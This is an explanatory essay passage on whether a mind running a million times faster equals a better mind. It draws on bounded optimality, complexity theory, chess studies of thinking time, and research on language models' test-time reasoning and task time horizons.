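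One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail as it moves along a belt. Suppose each letter takes one second to pass. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but needs two seconds for each, while a rough one reads 90% in half a second. The rough program is better for this machine because the careful one never finishes in time. On a machine four times faster, the careful program needs only half a second, so it is better.

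The best program for a slow machine may thus not be the best for a fast one. If the ordinary mind were bounded optimal for its brain, its million-times-faster copy might not be bounded optimal for its new hardware, because a different program could make better use of the extra speed. Under this definition, a mind does not rate higher just because it runs on a faster machine, and it may rate lower if it uses the extra speed poorly.

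Russell and Subramanian found exact bounded optimality hard to work with, partly because any small change in the machine can change which program is best. They therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program ℓ meets it if there is some fixed number k such that

V(ℓ, kM, n) ≥ V(ℓ′, M, n)

for every rival program ℓ′ and every sufficiently high level of difficulty n. Here kM is the same machine running k times faster, and V is the value in the worst case at that level. A program passes if a fixed speed-up would be enough for it to match any rival from then on.

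This fixed number could be a million, so a program that wasted 999,999 out of every million steps could still be asymptotically bounded optimal. But if one program needs n steps for a problem of difficulty n and another needs 2<sup>n</sup>, no fixed speed-up will let the second keep up with the first as n grows. At a difficulty of 20, the second program needs about 52,000 times as many steps as the first, and at 30 it needs about 36 million times as many. The looser standard counts how quickly the work grows as problems get harder and ignores any constant factor of speed.

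Ignoring constant factors in speed makes some difficult design problems manageable. Suppose a program does better the longer it runs, but has to know its deadline before it starts. If nobody knows the deadline, the machine can run the program for one second, then start again with two seconds, then four, eight and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. At any moment after the first second, the last completed run was longer than a quarter of the time that has passed. On a machine four times faster, this method therefore always has an answer at least as good as the program would give on the original machine if it knew the deadline. A standard that ignores constant factors treats the two as equally good, even though a factor of four can matter a great deal to someone dodging a car.

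### Speed as one ability among ten

Psychologists who study human intelligence usually treat speed as one ability among several. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does the same. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its framework is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how scores on different tests vary together. It gives equal weight to ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Speed is also one of the ten, and includes reading and writing speed, quick arithmetic and reaction time. On this scale, GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 overall, but only 3 out of 10 for speed.

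Speed can contribute at most 10 points in this framework, and a mind as quick as a well-educated adult already has them all. Being a million times quicker adds nothing unless the mind also uses its speed to improve its reasoning or mathematics. The framework does prevent one extreme ability from hiding a serious weakness elsewhere, so the fast guesser would get a very poor total.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasize breadth, so the weights do not show that speed makes up a tenth of intelligence. Evidence from people cannot settle the matter either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention a strong debate among psychologists about how intelligence correlates with "inspection time", roughly how brief a glimpse someone needs to make a simple visual judgment. Even if quick people tend to be better reasoners, something else about their brains might cause both advantages. An engineer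 could speed up a software mind and leave everything else the same, but nobody can do that with a person's brain.

### The four cases compared

The table below compares three of the four cases with the ordinary mind. It assumes the faster mind only gives the same answers sooner and the better mind solves more problems with the same time and computation.

| Measure | The same mind a million times faster | A million copies of it | A better mind at ordinary speed |
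|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | A million times higher | A million times higher, with enough problems to go around | A third higher in the exam example |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's timed test | Higher, but less so in a longer test | No change if they respond no sooner and act alike | Higher, once it has time to act |
| The same test, counting actions | No change | No change if they act alike | Higher |
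| Goertzel's measure, per unit of computation | No change | No change if they divide the work, lower if they repeat it | Higher |
| Yudkowsky's partial ordering | Higher if time counts as a resource, otherwise equal | No clear ranking, since they save time but need more hardware | Higher |
| Chollet's measure, per unit of experience | No change | No change if they learn alike | Higher if it learns more from the same experience |
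| Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality | May be worse, since another program might suit the faster machine better | Depends on how well the program uses a million machines | Better, on the same machine |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Up to 10 points higher, or no change if it was already as quick as an educated adult | No change if they respond no sooner and act alike | Higher, unless it already had full marks |

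## Can enough time make up for a lesser mind?

A fast mind might reach a better mind's answers if it used its speed to think for longer rather than to answer sooner. That depends on whether a lesser mind only needs more time or has limits that time cannot remove.

### The fast dog

Vinge doubted that a sped-up dog would gain any human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh uses this doubt to argue against people who expect faster computers to lead to runaway machine intelligence. A faster dog, he says, is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, "and not just faster", although nobody can say exactly what the difference is. Teaching doesn't seem to close the gap either. Bostrom notes in *Forms of superintelligence* that many human abilities remain far less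 developed in chimpanzees and dolphins, even after people train them intensively.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, objects that nobody has run the experiment. He thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, since its brain is a network of neurons much like ours. He points to people who lack most of their brain tissue and still think almost normally, which suggests that brain structures are more flexible than they look. He also mentions the Intel 286, a 1980s chip that was too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if sped up.

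The chip is a poor comparison because it would need a working speech-recognition program, and the dispute is about whether a dog has anything similar for chess. The people with missing tissue still had human brains, so their cases are weak evidence about dogs. If dogs were merely slow, a twelve-year-old dog should be slightly closer to playing chess than a two-year-old dog, but nobody seems to have observed this. The example is reasonable speculation, though Yampolskiy is right that it will remain speculation until someone can simulate a dog.

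If Vinge and Walsh are right, enough speed won't turn every mind into a better one, but they have not shown that people are in the dog's position. Unlike a dog, a person can read instructions, write down a result for later and ask what they are doing wrong, so a thousand extra years may help a person a great deal and a dog hardly at all. Vinge added that the outcome might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up.

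### Paper and patience

In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. A universal version of this machine can run any program written on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, it can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can.

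In his 1997 message about genius dogs, Bostrom pointed out that any person of normal intelligence could do this machine's job, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a superintelligence's thinking is also a computation, a person who worked fast enough could produce the same results, "provided she run an appropriate program". Bostrom guessed that a general recipe for intelligence might be short enough to memorize. If it weren't, she could read it from the paper.

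He then gave the dogs the same job. Trainers teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, using colored lights as input and a push of the paw as output. They upload the dogs' brains to a very large computer, where the virtual dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, so the majority's answer counts, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program they run could simulate a human genius.

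A fast dog can therefore help to play excellent chess, but the skill comes entirely from the program, and the dog does not know that it is playing chess. The person with the scrap paper is in the same position as Searle's man in the Chinese room.

She would also be extremely slow. Suppose the better mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations for each second of thought, Sejnowski's estimate for the brain, and she takes ten seconds to do one operation on paper. At ordinary speed, she would need about 317 million years to reproduce one second of its thinking. At a million times that speed, she would need 317 years for each second and more than a million years for an hour. If a program could get the same results with a billion times fewer operations, she would need ten seconds for each of the better mind's seconds at the faster speed. The practical value of the argument depends heavily on Bostrom's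 guess that a compact recipe exists.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also asks why a person's abilities should include what they can do with pencil and paper but not what they can do with a computer. If tools count, a person with a superintelligent computer is already superintelligent. Without tools, a person can follow only programs that fit in their head.

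### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) makes the stronger claim that human brains can think anything that an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can remove both limitations. He reasons that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. On this view, people are "universal explainers", able to arrive at any explanation that any other mind could. Deutsch is replying to the fear that machines will become so much better at thinking that we will be like insects to them.

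Some people suspect that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch answers that if the only obstacles are speed and memory, computers can help us as pencil and paper have for centuries. He cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Bostrom's person could produce a genius's results without understanding them, but Deutsch means that she could come to understand them.

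His view is consistent with the example of the fast dog. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an ape could run the program of a human mind, although installing it would take intricate changes to the ape's neurons. The ape lacks the right software, and presumably a dog does too. Running the dog's software faster would not change the software. Deutsch thus believes in one great step, from minds that cannot create explanations to minds that can, and no further step after that.

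The theory of computation doesn't establish that enough time can make up for a lesser mind. Yampolskiy reports that some experts consider human-level intelligence special because an idealized person with unlimited resources can compute exactly what a universal machine can. But Bostrom's poodles can do that too, so this ability cannot be what separates people from dogs. Deutsch's argument also requires the ability to create explanations, and for this he relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all new knowledge comes from making guesses and criticizing them. Even if every mind must work that way, one mind's guesses may be much better than another's.

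### Limited memory

Another contributor to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no person has. Limited memory restricts which theories a mind can consider, and the contributor calls this "effectively a qualitative limit".

Paper helps with storage, but a reader still has to bring the notes back into working memory, which according to *Forms of superintelligence* holds only four or five items. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp at once relationships that people can only work through by "plodding calculation". Running a mind a million times faster doesn't enlarge its working memory, so it would still have to work through these relationships step by step, though it would finish sooner.

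Deutsch answers that we could add memory as well as speed. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain so easily. Even if Deutsch is right about the technology, a mind with far more memory is no longer the same mind running faster. His argument would then show that speed and memory together can make up for a lesser mind, but not that speed alone can.

### Finding the right program

A person can follow a better mind's program only if someone gives it to them. Aaronson reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that there might be an efficient program that converses like a human, but that finding it would take an impossible amount of computing. The same could be true of a program for a better mind. If its shortest description were 1,000 bits long, someone trying descriptions of that length at random would have 2<sup>1000</sup> possibilities to search.

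People don't have to search at random. As Aaronson explains, a tornado in a junkyard would practically never assemble an airplane, while evolution can build complicated things because it keeps what works and improves on it. A fast mind could also build on its partial successes, but it would need to recognize them, and a dog trying to invent chess would not know which of its ideas were promising.

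Deutsch accepts that thinking is a search through a space of ideas too large for anyone to exhaust. His account of prehistory also suggests that able brains and a great deal of time are not enough for progress. He argues that people had the capacity for creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would live through 200,000 years in 73 days. If it started with a similar habit of suppressing new ideas, it might make just as little progress in that time.

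Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that with so many people affected, the cause must be software rather than defective brains, and that they could learn what they needed if they wanted to and had the right cultural background. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to badly enough to learn it.

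Patel thought genes were a better explanation, since identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch answered that the cause could be something the researchers had not controlled for, such as how adults respond to a child's appearance. The twin studies are good evidence that people differ in how far they get in an ordinary lifetime, but no one has tested whether a slower learner would catch up if given a thousand years. Deutsch's reply also gives less support than it seems to for the idea that speed is enough, because on his account a learner needs motivation and a culture to learn from as well as time.

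### Following steps and understanding them

Suppose someone does supply the program, and the fast mind carries it out perfectly. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, would say that the mind has computed the answer but may not have solved the problem. One of their examples is a program that responds to any two single-digit numbers with a random number from 0 to 18. It sometimes gives the correct sum, but it has no procedure for addition. They argue that a giant table of answers like Block's is not much better.

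A better mind's program doesn't have to be random or a lookup table. Aaronson describes a common reply to Searle that a compact, efficient program able to hold a conversation would have to contain abstract concepts and some capacity for learning and reasoning. He finds this interesting but hesitates to conclude that efficiency makes a program conscious. Even if the reply is correct, the understanding would belong to the program rather than to the person working through it on paper.

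The person might still learn from the results. If the program produced a proof, they could spend a century studying it until they understood why each step was there. Mathematicians often learn from cleverer colleagues in this way. But finding a proof takes more than the ability to follow it, so someone could accept that people can understand anything and still doubt that they could discover it all themselves.

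### What a million-fold speed-up buys

How much further the fast mind gets also depends on how quickly the work grows as problems get larger. Suppose the ordinary mind needs a full day to finish a problem of size 50, where the size might be the number of names to sort or cities to visit. The fast copy can carry out a million times as many steps in that day.

| For a problem of size n, the work grows in proportion to | Largest problem the fast copy can finish in a day | Gain |
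|---|---|---|
| n | 50 million | A million times larger |
| n<sup>2</sup> | 50,000 | A thousand times larger |
| n<sup>3</sup> | 5,000 | A hundred times larger |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | About 70 | About 20 units larger |
| n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) | 53 | 3 units larger |

If the work grows as n<sup>3</sup>, the new size m satisfies m<sup>3</sup> = 1,000,000 × n<sup>3</sup>, so m is 100 times n. If it grows as 2<sup>n</sup>, then 2<sup>m</sup> = 1,000,000 × 2<sup>n</sup>, and

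m = n + log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) ≈ n + 20

Each extra unit doubles the work, and a million is about 20 doublings. A second million-fold speed-up would add only another 20 units.

Deutsch concedes that this limits people as well as machines. In his interview with Patel, he mentions the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and says that many cases of it would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. With ten cities, there are 181,440 routes. An ordinary mind that checked one a minute without a break would need 126 days, and the fast copy would need 11 seconds. With 15 cities, the fast copy would need a month. With 25, it would need about 590 billion years, more than 40 times the age of the universe.

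Chess has the same difficulty. If every position had 35 legal moves, a player who examined every line of play could use a million-fold speed-up to look only about four moves further ahead, two for each side. If a better player could tell at a glance which six moves were worth considering, looking ten moves ahead would mean examining about 60 million lines instead of 2.8 million billion. As long as the best move was always among the six, this judgment would save as much time as a 46-million-fold speed-up.

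Deutsch says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design has come from narrowing their attention to promising moves. That leaves out faster chips, but narrowing the search also makes the chips more useful. If a program considers six moves at each turn instead of 35, a million-fold speed-up lets it look nearly eight moves further ahead instead of nearly four.

### Why a better method can beat any practical speed-up

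Aaronson argues that some gaps in computation time are so large that "one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". Philosophers often assume that computation time is a practical detail once we know a problem is computable, but the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book is not just a matter of patience. If Aaronson is right, it is misleading to say that an ordinary mind lacks only time when it would need trillions more years.

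One of his examples is the pigeonhole principle, which implies that eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. Given this problem as a logical formula, standard programs try one arrangement after another without identifying why they all fail. There are 10<sup>11</sup> ways to put eleven pigeons into ten holes. Checking one a second would take about 3,200 years, or 28 hours at a million times that speed. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, checking at the faster rate would still take about 66 trillion years. A child who notices that there are more pigeons than holes can solve either problem in a moment.

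Factoring large numbers is another example, though the shortcuts are less obvious. Trying every divisor of an n-digit number takes roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps, while the best method Aaronson cites takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. For a 1,000-digit number, the better method reduces the exponent from 1,000 to 10. Running the simple method a million times faster has the same effect as reducing it to 980. These formulas leave out constants that make the actual work much larger, but the difference between the methods is still enormous.

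Growth rates can also mislead. Aaronson admits that a method taking 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n<sup>10,000</sup>, even though theorists call the first inefficient and the second efficient. A million-fold speed-up would let the first handle problems about 1.4 billion units larger, but the second only problems 0.14% larger. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI programs often get good results on hard problems by using rules of thumb. He still expects some problems to be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence.

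A better method helps only the minds that know it, but people invented these factoring methods while thinking at ordinary speed. An ordinary mind with 2,700 subjective years a day might invent them too, along with many others. If a fast mind can use its time to find a better method, it doesn't have to complete an exponential search by brute force. This is the best reason to think that time can sometimes make up for ability.

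A better mind also can't find a shortcut that doesn't exist. Aaronson reported in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists assume some problems have answers that are easy to check but that no efficient method can find in every case. According to a 2015 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, further progress on such problems would have to come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. So if a problem requires exhaustive search, the fast mind will beat the better mind, but only by about 20 units. The better mind will win by far more if it alone can see a shortcut.

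### Hutter's ceiling

Some tasks have a limit on how well anyone can perform. Hutter imagines a world consisting only of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A perfect player never loses, and no one can play more intelligently than that. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so a person who examined one a second could get through them all in just over four days. Players who reach this ceiling can differ only in speed and in the information available to them, and in noughts and crosses both players can see the whole board. Making a perfect player a million times faster would only shorten the games.

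Chess also has a ceiling, but it is much further away. A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game, assuming both sides always choose their best move. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build such a player, though probably not one for Go. In practice, players can keep improving without reaching the ceiling, and more speed, knowledge and better judgment can all help.

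Hutter applies the same idea to intelligence in general. AIXI has the highest possible score on his and Legg's measure, and he asks how far below it people are. If we were close, a machine with vast computing power might be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible to us. He doubts that we are so close, though he "cannot rule it out".

The size of the gap is hard to interpret even for a single game, because it depends on the scale. If perfect play scores 1, players at 0.999 and 0.99 seem almost equal. But Hutter points out that one could equally well measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. The two players would then score 1,000 and 100, and a perfect player would score infinity. He finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but adds that a tiny difference near the top might still decide who survives or gains power.

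Humans are probably closer to the best possible performance on some tasks than on others. A careful adult with paper can do long multiplication perfectly, so a calculator is better mainly because it is faster. In chess, people clearly fall short of the best possible play. Bostrom suggests in *Forms of superintelligence* that we may fall furthest short on problems with many interdependent parts, where nobody can check one step without the rest, and on problems that require a new way of representing the subject. He thinks these may include some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs, and perhaps philosophy. He compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs".

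Slow progress in philosophy is weak evidence for this, because the questions might be just as hard for any mind, or have no answers. Hutter describes a better test, in which people would watch a slow-motion recording of his society of much faster minds. They could understand it unless they were far below the ceiling, in which case slowing the recording would help them no more than a slow-motion chess lesson helps a dog. Hutter thinks people are probably not close enough to the ceiling to follow.

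## What happens when people and machines get more time to think?

When a decision has a fixed deadline, a faster mind has more time to think. Studies of how performance changes with thinking time are therefore the closest we have to experiments on how much speed helps. None of them varies thinking time by anything close to a factor of a million, so the overall trend matters more than the result for any single amount of time.

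### Chess at different speeds

While a chess player thinks, the position doesn't change and no new evidence arrives, so a chess clock controls thinking time and little else. In 2003, the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games that top grandmasters had played at different speeds. They took rapid and blindfold games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, and classical games between the same players. They then used a strong chess program to find blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's first choice. The psychologist Gobet reports their findings in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

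| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Six times as much thinking prevented about a quarter of the blunders. Six is roughly 2.6 doublings, so each doubling removed about 11% of the remaining blunders. Nobody knows whether that rate would hold for all 20 doublings in a million-fold speed-up, but if it did, a grandmaster would go from one blunder in 200 moves to one in about 2,200.

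Chabris and Hearst called the difference between classical and rapid games "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence that looking ahead matters more in expert chess than earlier psychologists had believed. Gobet disagrees. He thinks a 36.5% rise in blunders is modest for such a large cut in thinking time, and would have been larger if grandmasters relied mainly on searching through possible moves. In his view, the numbers fit a theory in which experts recognize familiar patterns of pieces that suggest good moves.

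His inference is too quick. Even a player who considers just six moves per turn needs six times as much time to look one turn further ahead. We should therefore expect a small loss from someone who relies on search, too, so we can't use the blunder rates to decide between the two theories. Gobet makes the better point that a program looking for blunders detects only gross tactical mistakes, while top players arguably lose more games through an accumulation of small errors. Extra time might prevent many of these small errors without changing the blunder rate much.

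Gobet and Simon's earlier study, *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), measured results instead of mistakes. It examined Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once and had little time to look ahead in any game. His results were only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments. With four more matches included, Gobet puts his median performance at 2,682 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, which was still among the best in the world. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.) Kasparov could evidently use most of what made him better than other people within seconds.

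### Who gains most from extra time?

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud about positions. He found that world-class players focused on promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, but did not consider many more moves. According to Gobet, de Groot thought that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

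Fifteen minutes is 180 times as long as five seconds, so an amateur whose mind ran 180 times faster would still have lagged behind Euwe. This is a rare direct comparison between a faster mind and a better one. We can't infer from it what would happen at a million times the speed, when five seconds would give the amateur 58 days with the position. They could do a great deal of analysis in that time, especially if they could take notes.

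Chess players who do well at normal speed mostly do well in fast games too. Burns, in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), used records of blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

But the size of the gaps between players depends on the speed of play. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, studied players of various strengths on an online chess server, and then world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as the time limits got tighter. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

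These findings are compatible, because a faster game can narrow the gaps between players while leaving their ranking nearly unchanged. Van Harreveld and colleagues' result also means that the better player's advantage grows when both players have more time. One possible explanation is that fast games contain more random accidents, such as a piece left where the opponent can take it, and accidents help the weaker side. Whatever the cause, the result gives little reason to expect that a mediocre thinker and an excellent one would converge if both could think for long enough.

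Extra time can also help weaker players. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave experts and less skilled players tactical chess problems with a clear best move, and used a chess program to compare the move each player first preferred with the one they finally chose. Both groups improved significantly by thinking for longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones. According to *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. Tactics depend on working out exact sequences of moves, and extra time should help with that kind of serial work.

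Good players also know when to stop and think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million online games. They estimated the value of thinking in each position by measuring how much better the chess program Stockfish's move was after a deep search (depth 15) than after a very shallow one (depth 1). Players spent longer on positions where thinking was more valuable, and this tendency was stronger among better players.

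Even a very fast mind would do better if it could tell which positions deserve the most thought. In a game with ten minutes per player, a mind running a million times faster would have 19 subjective years to think. It could think hard about every position, but it still could not explore every line of play.

### Chess programs and diminishing returns

A chess program doesn't get tired or bored, so it shows the effect of extra time more clearly than a person does. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play one another. The versions differed only in how far ahead they searched. Each extra turn of search added about 200 rating points on average, but the gains were larger at shallow depths. In 2001, Ernst Heinz ran much longer matches between versions of a later program and confirmed that the gains shrink with depth.

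These gains are modest relative to the computation they require. With 35 legal moves, a typical number, a program that skips lines of play that cannot affect its decision needs at best about six times as long (roughly the square root of 35) to search one turn further. Six times as long is about 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per turn is a little under 80 points per doubling. A program 80 points stronger than its opponent would score about 61%.

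At a constant 77 points per doubling, a million-fold speed-up, or about 20 doublings, would add about 1,500 points, which is more than the difference between a casual club player and a world champion. If each doubling instead added only nine-tenths as much as the one before, the first 20 would add just under 700 points and the next 20 only about 80. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the rate of decline, and experiments that cover a few doublings cannot establish it for the twentieth. Matches between versions of the same program may also exaggerate the benefit of depth, because the deeper searcher examines everything its opponent does and a little more.

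Some decline in the benefit of extra thinking time is inevitable in chess. As a program approaches Hutter's ceiling, it already finds the best move in most positions, and searching longer in those positions doesn't change its choice.

Extra time has still helped chess programs more than it could help any human player. Gobet observes that computers must search vastly more positions than people to reach the same standard, but that they can make up for missing knowledge this way and people can't. Programs like Stockfish now combine knowledge with search. Russek and colleagues explain that Stockfish uses a neural network to judge each position and a search to refine that judgment. A better network improves the program even if it searches no further, while a faster processor lets it search further with the same network. For chess programs, at least, engineers can therefore measure how much of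 an improvement comes from speed.

### How a language model thinks for longer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to multiply 347 by 289 and answer at once, it must choose the first digit of the answer after a single pass through its network. But it can also write down that 347 × 200 is 69,400, that 347 × 80 is 27,760 and that 347 × 9 is 3,123, then add these to get 100,283. Each token it writes allows another pass through the network, and the intermediate results stay in the text, where later passes can use them.

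Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, group the popular ways of using more computation on an answer into four types. A model can write a long chain of reasoning, as in the multiplication, or correct a draft over several rounds. It can also explore a tree of possible next steps, like a chess program, or produce many separate answers at once and use some procedure to select one. A single mind that thinks for longer is most like a model that writes longer chains or corrects its drafts, since each step can depend on everything before it.

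The approach became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced a model called o1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason well by rewarding it for correct solutions. In the same announcement, however, OpenAI reported that the finished model's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation it was allowed per question, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

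When a model's score rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale of thinking time, extra speed helps a lot at first and then less and less. Suppose a model gets 60% and gains five points with each doubling. It needs 16 times as much thinking to reach 80%, and 256 times as much to reach 100%. A million-fold speed-up would take it to about 160%, which is impossible, so the line has to flatten somewhere. This may only mean that the questions have become too easy, and a harder test could show whether the model would continue to improve.

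### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

On some tasks, models become less accurate when they reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues looked for such tasks. They counted a trend only if the confidence intervals did not overlap and accuracy changed by more than two percentage points, or by a comparable amount on numerical estimation tasks. Models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the team designed tasks that might trip up a model that thinks too much.

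In one of these, the model has to say how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The question also includes a useless detail, such as a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. The answer is two, but some models became more likely to get it wrong as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the percentage. In another task, the model has to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study are the best predictor, but with longer reasoning, models gave more weight to plausible but less useful facts, such as how much the students slept.

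People make similar mistakes when they talk themselves out of a correct first impression. These mistakes would be a serious problem for a mind running a million times faster, because if it had a slight tendency to overinterpret, it could spend centuries doing so. It could stop early, but it would need to know which questions benefit from more thought. Russek and colleagues' study of chess players suggests that knowing this is part of being good at something.

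Gema and colleagues also tested models on older tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning did very little harm on those tasks. Larger models and longer reasoning thus seem to go wrong in different ways, so they should count as different kinds of improvement even though both use more computation.

The same number of extra reasoning steps can also help one system and harm another. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports tests of models that answer questions about sound recordings. Before any training in reasoning, a model's accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After ordinary training with rewards for right answers, accuracy varied, with no clear benefit from longer reasoning. Accuracy climbed steadily, to 76.5%, only when the researchers also rewarded good reasoning along the way. When they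 penalized overthinking as well, accuracy reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or about two sentences.

This is strong evidence that time is not equally useful to every mind. Running the untrained model faster would have let it reach worse answers before the deadline. Training made the same amount of time useful to the model, and then reduced how much it needed.

### A small model with more time against a large one

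A larger model does more computation per token, so a small one can write many more tokens with the same total computation. Researchers can therefore compare a lesser mind that thinks for longer with a better mind that thinks briefly. Charlie Snell and colleagues did this on mathematics problems in 2024, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. With total computation held equal, a small model that used its extra steps well could outperform a model 14 times larger.

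The small model could do so only on problems that it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, where it almost never succeeded, additional steps helped little, and using the computation to train a larger model worked better. Repeated attempts show why. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance is one in a million, 20 attempts raise it to only about one in 50,000.

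A million-fold speed-up would change that calculation. A million attempts at a one-in-a-million problem succeed about 63% of the time, provided that the attempts are independent and someone can recognize the right answer. A problem with odds of one in a trillion would still be out of reach, and a mind that lacks a necessary idea may have no chance at all. Speed therefore increases the range of problems that can be solved with more time, but some problems still need a better mind.

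### Tasks that take hours

Much of the work people value takes far longer than exam questions, which take minutes. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Human experts and AI agents (models that can use tools, for example to run their own programs) worked on the problems under the same time limits. One problem was to make a piece of code for graphics chips run as fast as possible.

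Every agent METR tested outperformed the human experts with two hours in total, but the experts overtook the best agents with eight. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and most scored close to zero, though a few were excellent. o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a different way to make the chip code run faster than any human expert's solution.

The 2024 agents behaved much like a fast mind of moderate ability. They took an early lead because they could try so many things, but gained little from the remaining hours. People spent the first hours understanding the problem, then built on what they had learned. A comparison at two hours would have shown the agents to be better AI researchers, while one at eight hours would have favored the people.

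METR found that people continued to improve rapidly beyond eight hours, but for these longer budgets it took the best result from several experts who had worked separately. A total of 32 hours meant four people working for eight hours each. The improvement beyond eight hours therefore reflects the benefit of having more people, and one expert who worked for 32 hours might have done better or worse.

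Later models can complete much longer tasks. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from the newsletter Import AI, lists rough time horizons.

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
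| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The hours in the last column measure difficulty by how long a person would need, not how long the model took. A model with a 12-hour horizon could finish a task at that level in 20 minutes or in two days.

The horizon grew by a factor of 1,440 between the first row and the last. Faster output can't explain much of that, since large models still produce only about 50 tokens a second at their standard speeds. Longer reasoning explains some of it, because models from o1 onward write far more before they answer. But GPT-3.5 would not have matched Claude Opus 4.6 if given 1,440 times as many tokens, because it would mostly have lost track of what it was doing. Better training lets the newer models keep long tasks on course. No one has measured how much of the growth each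 cause accounts for.

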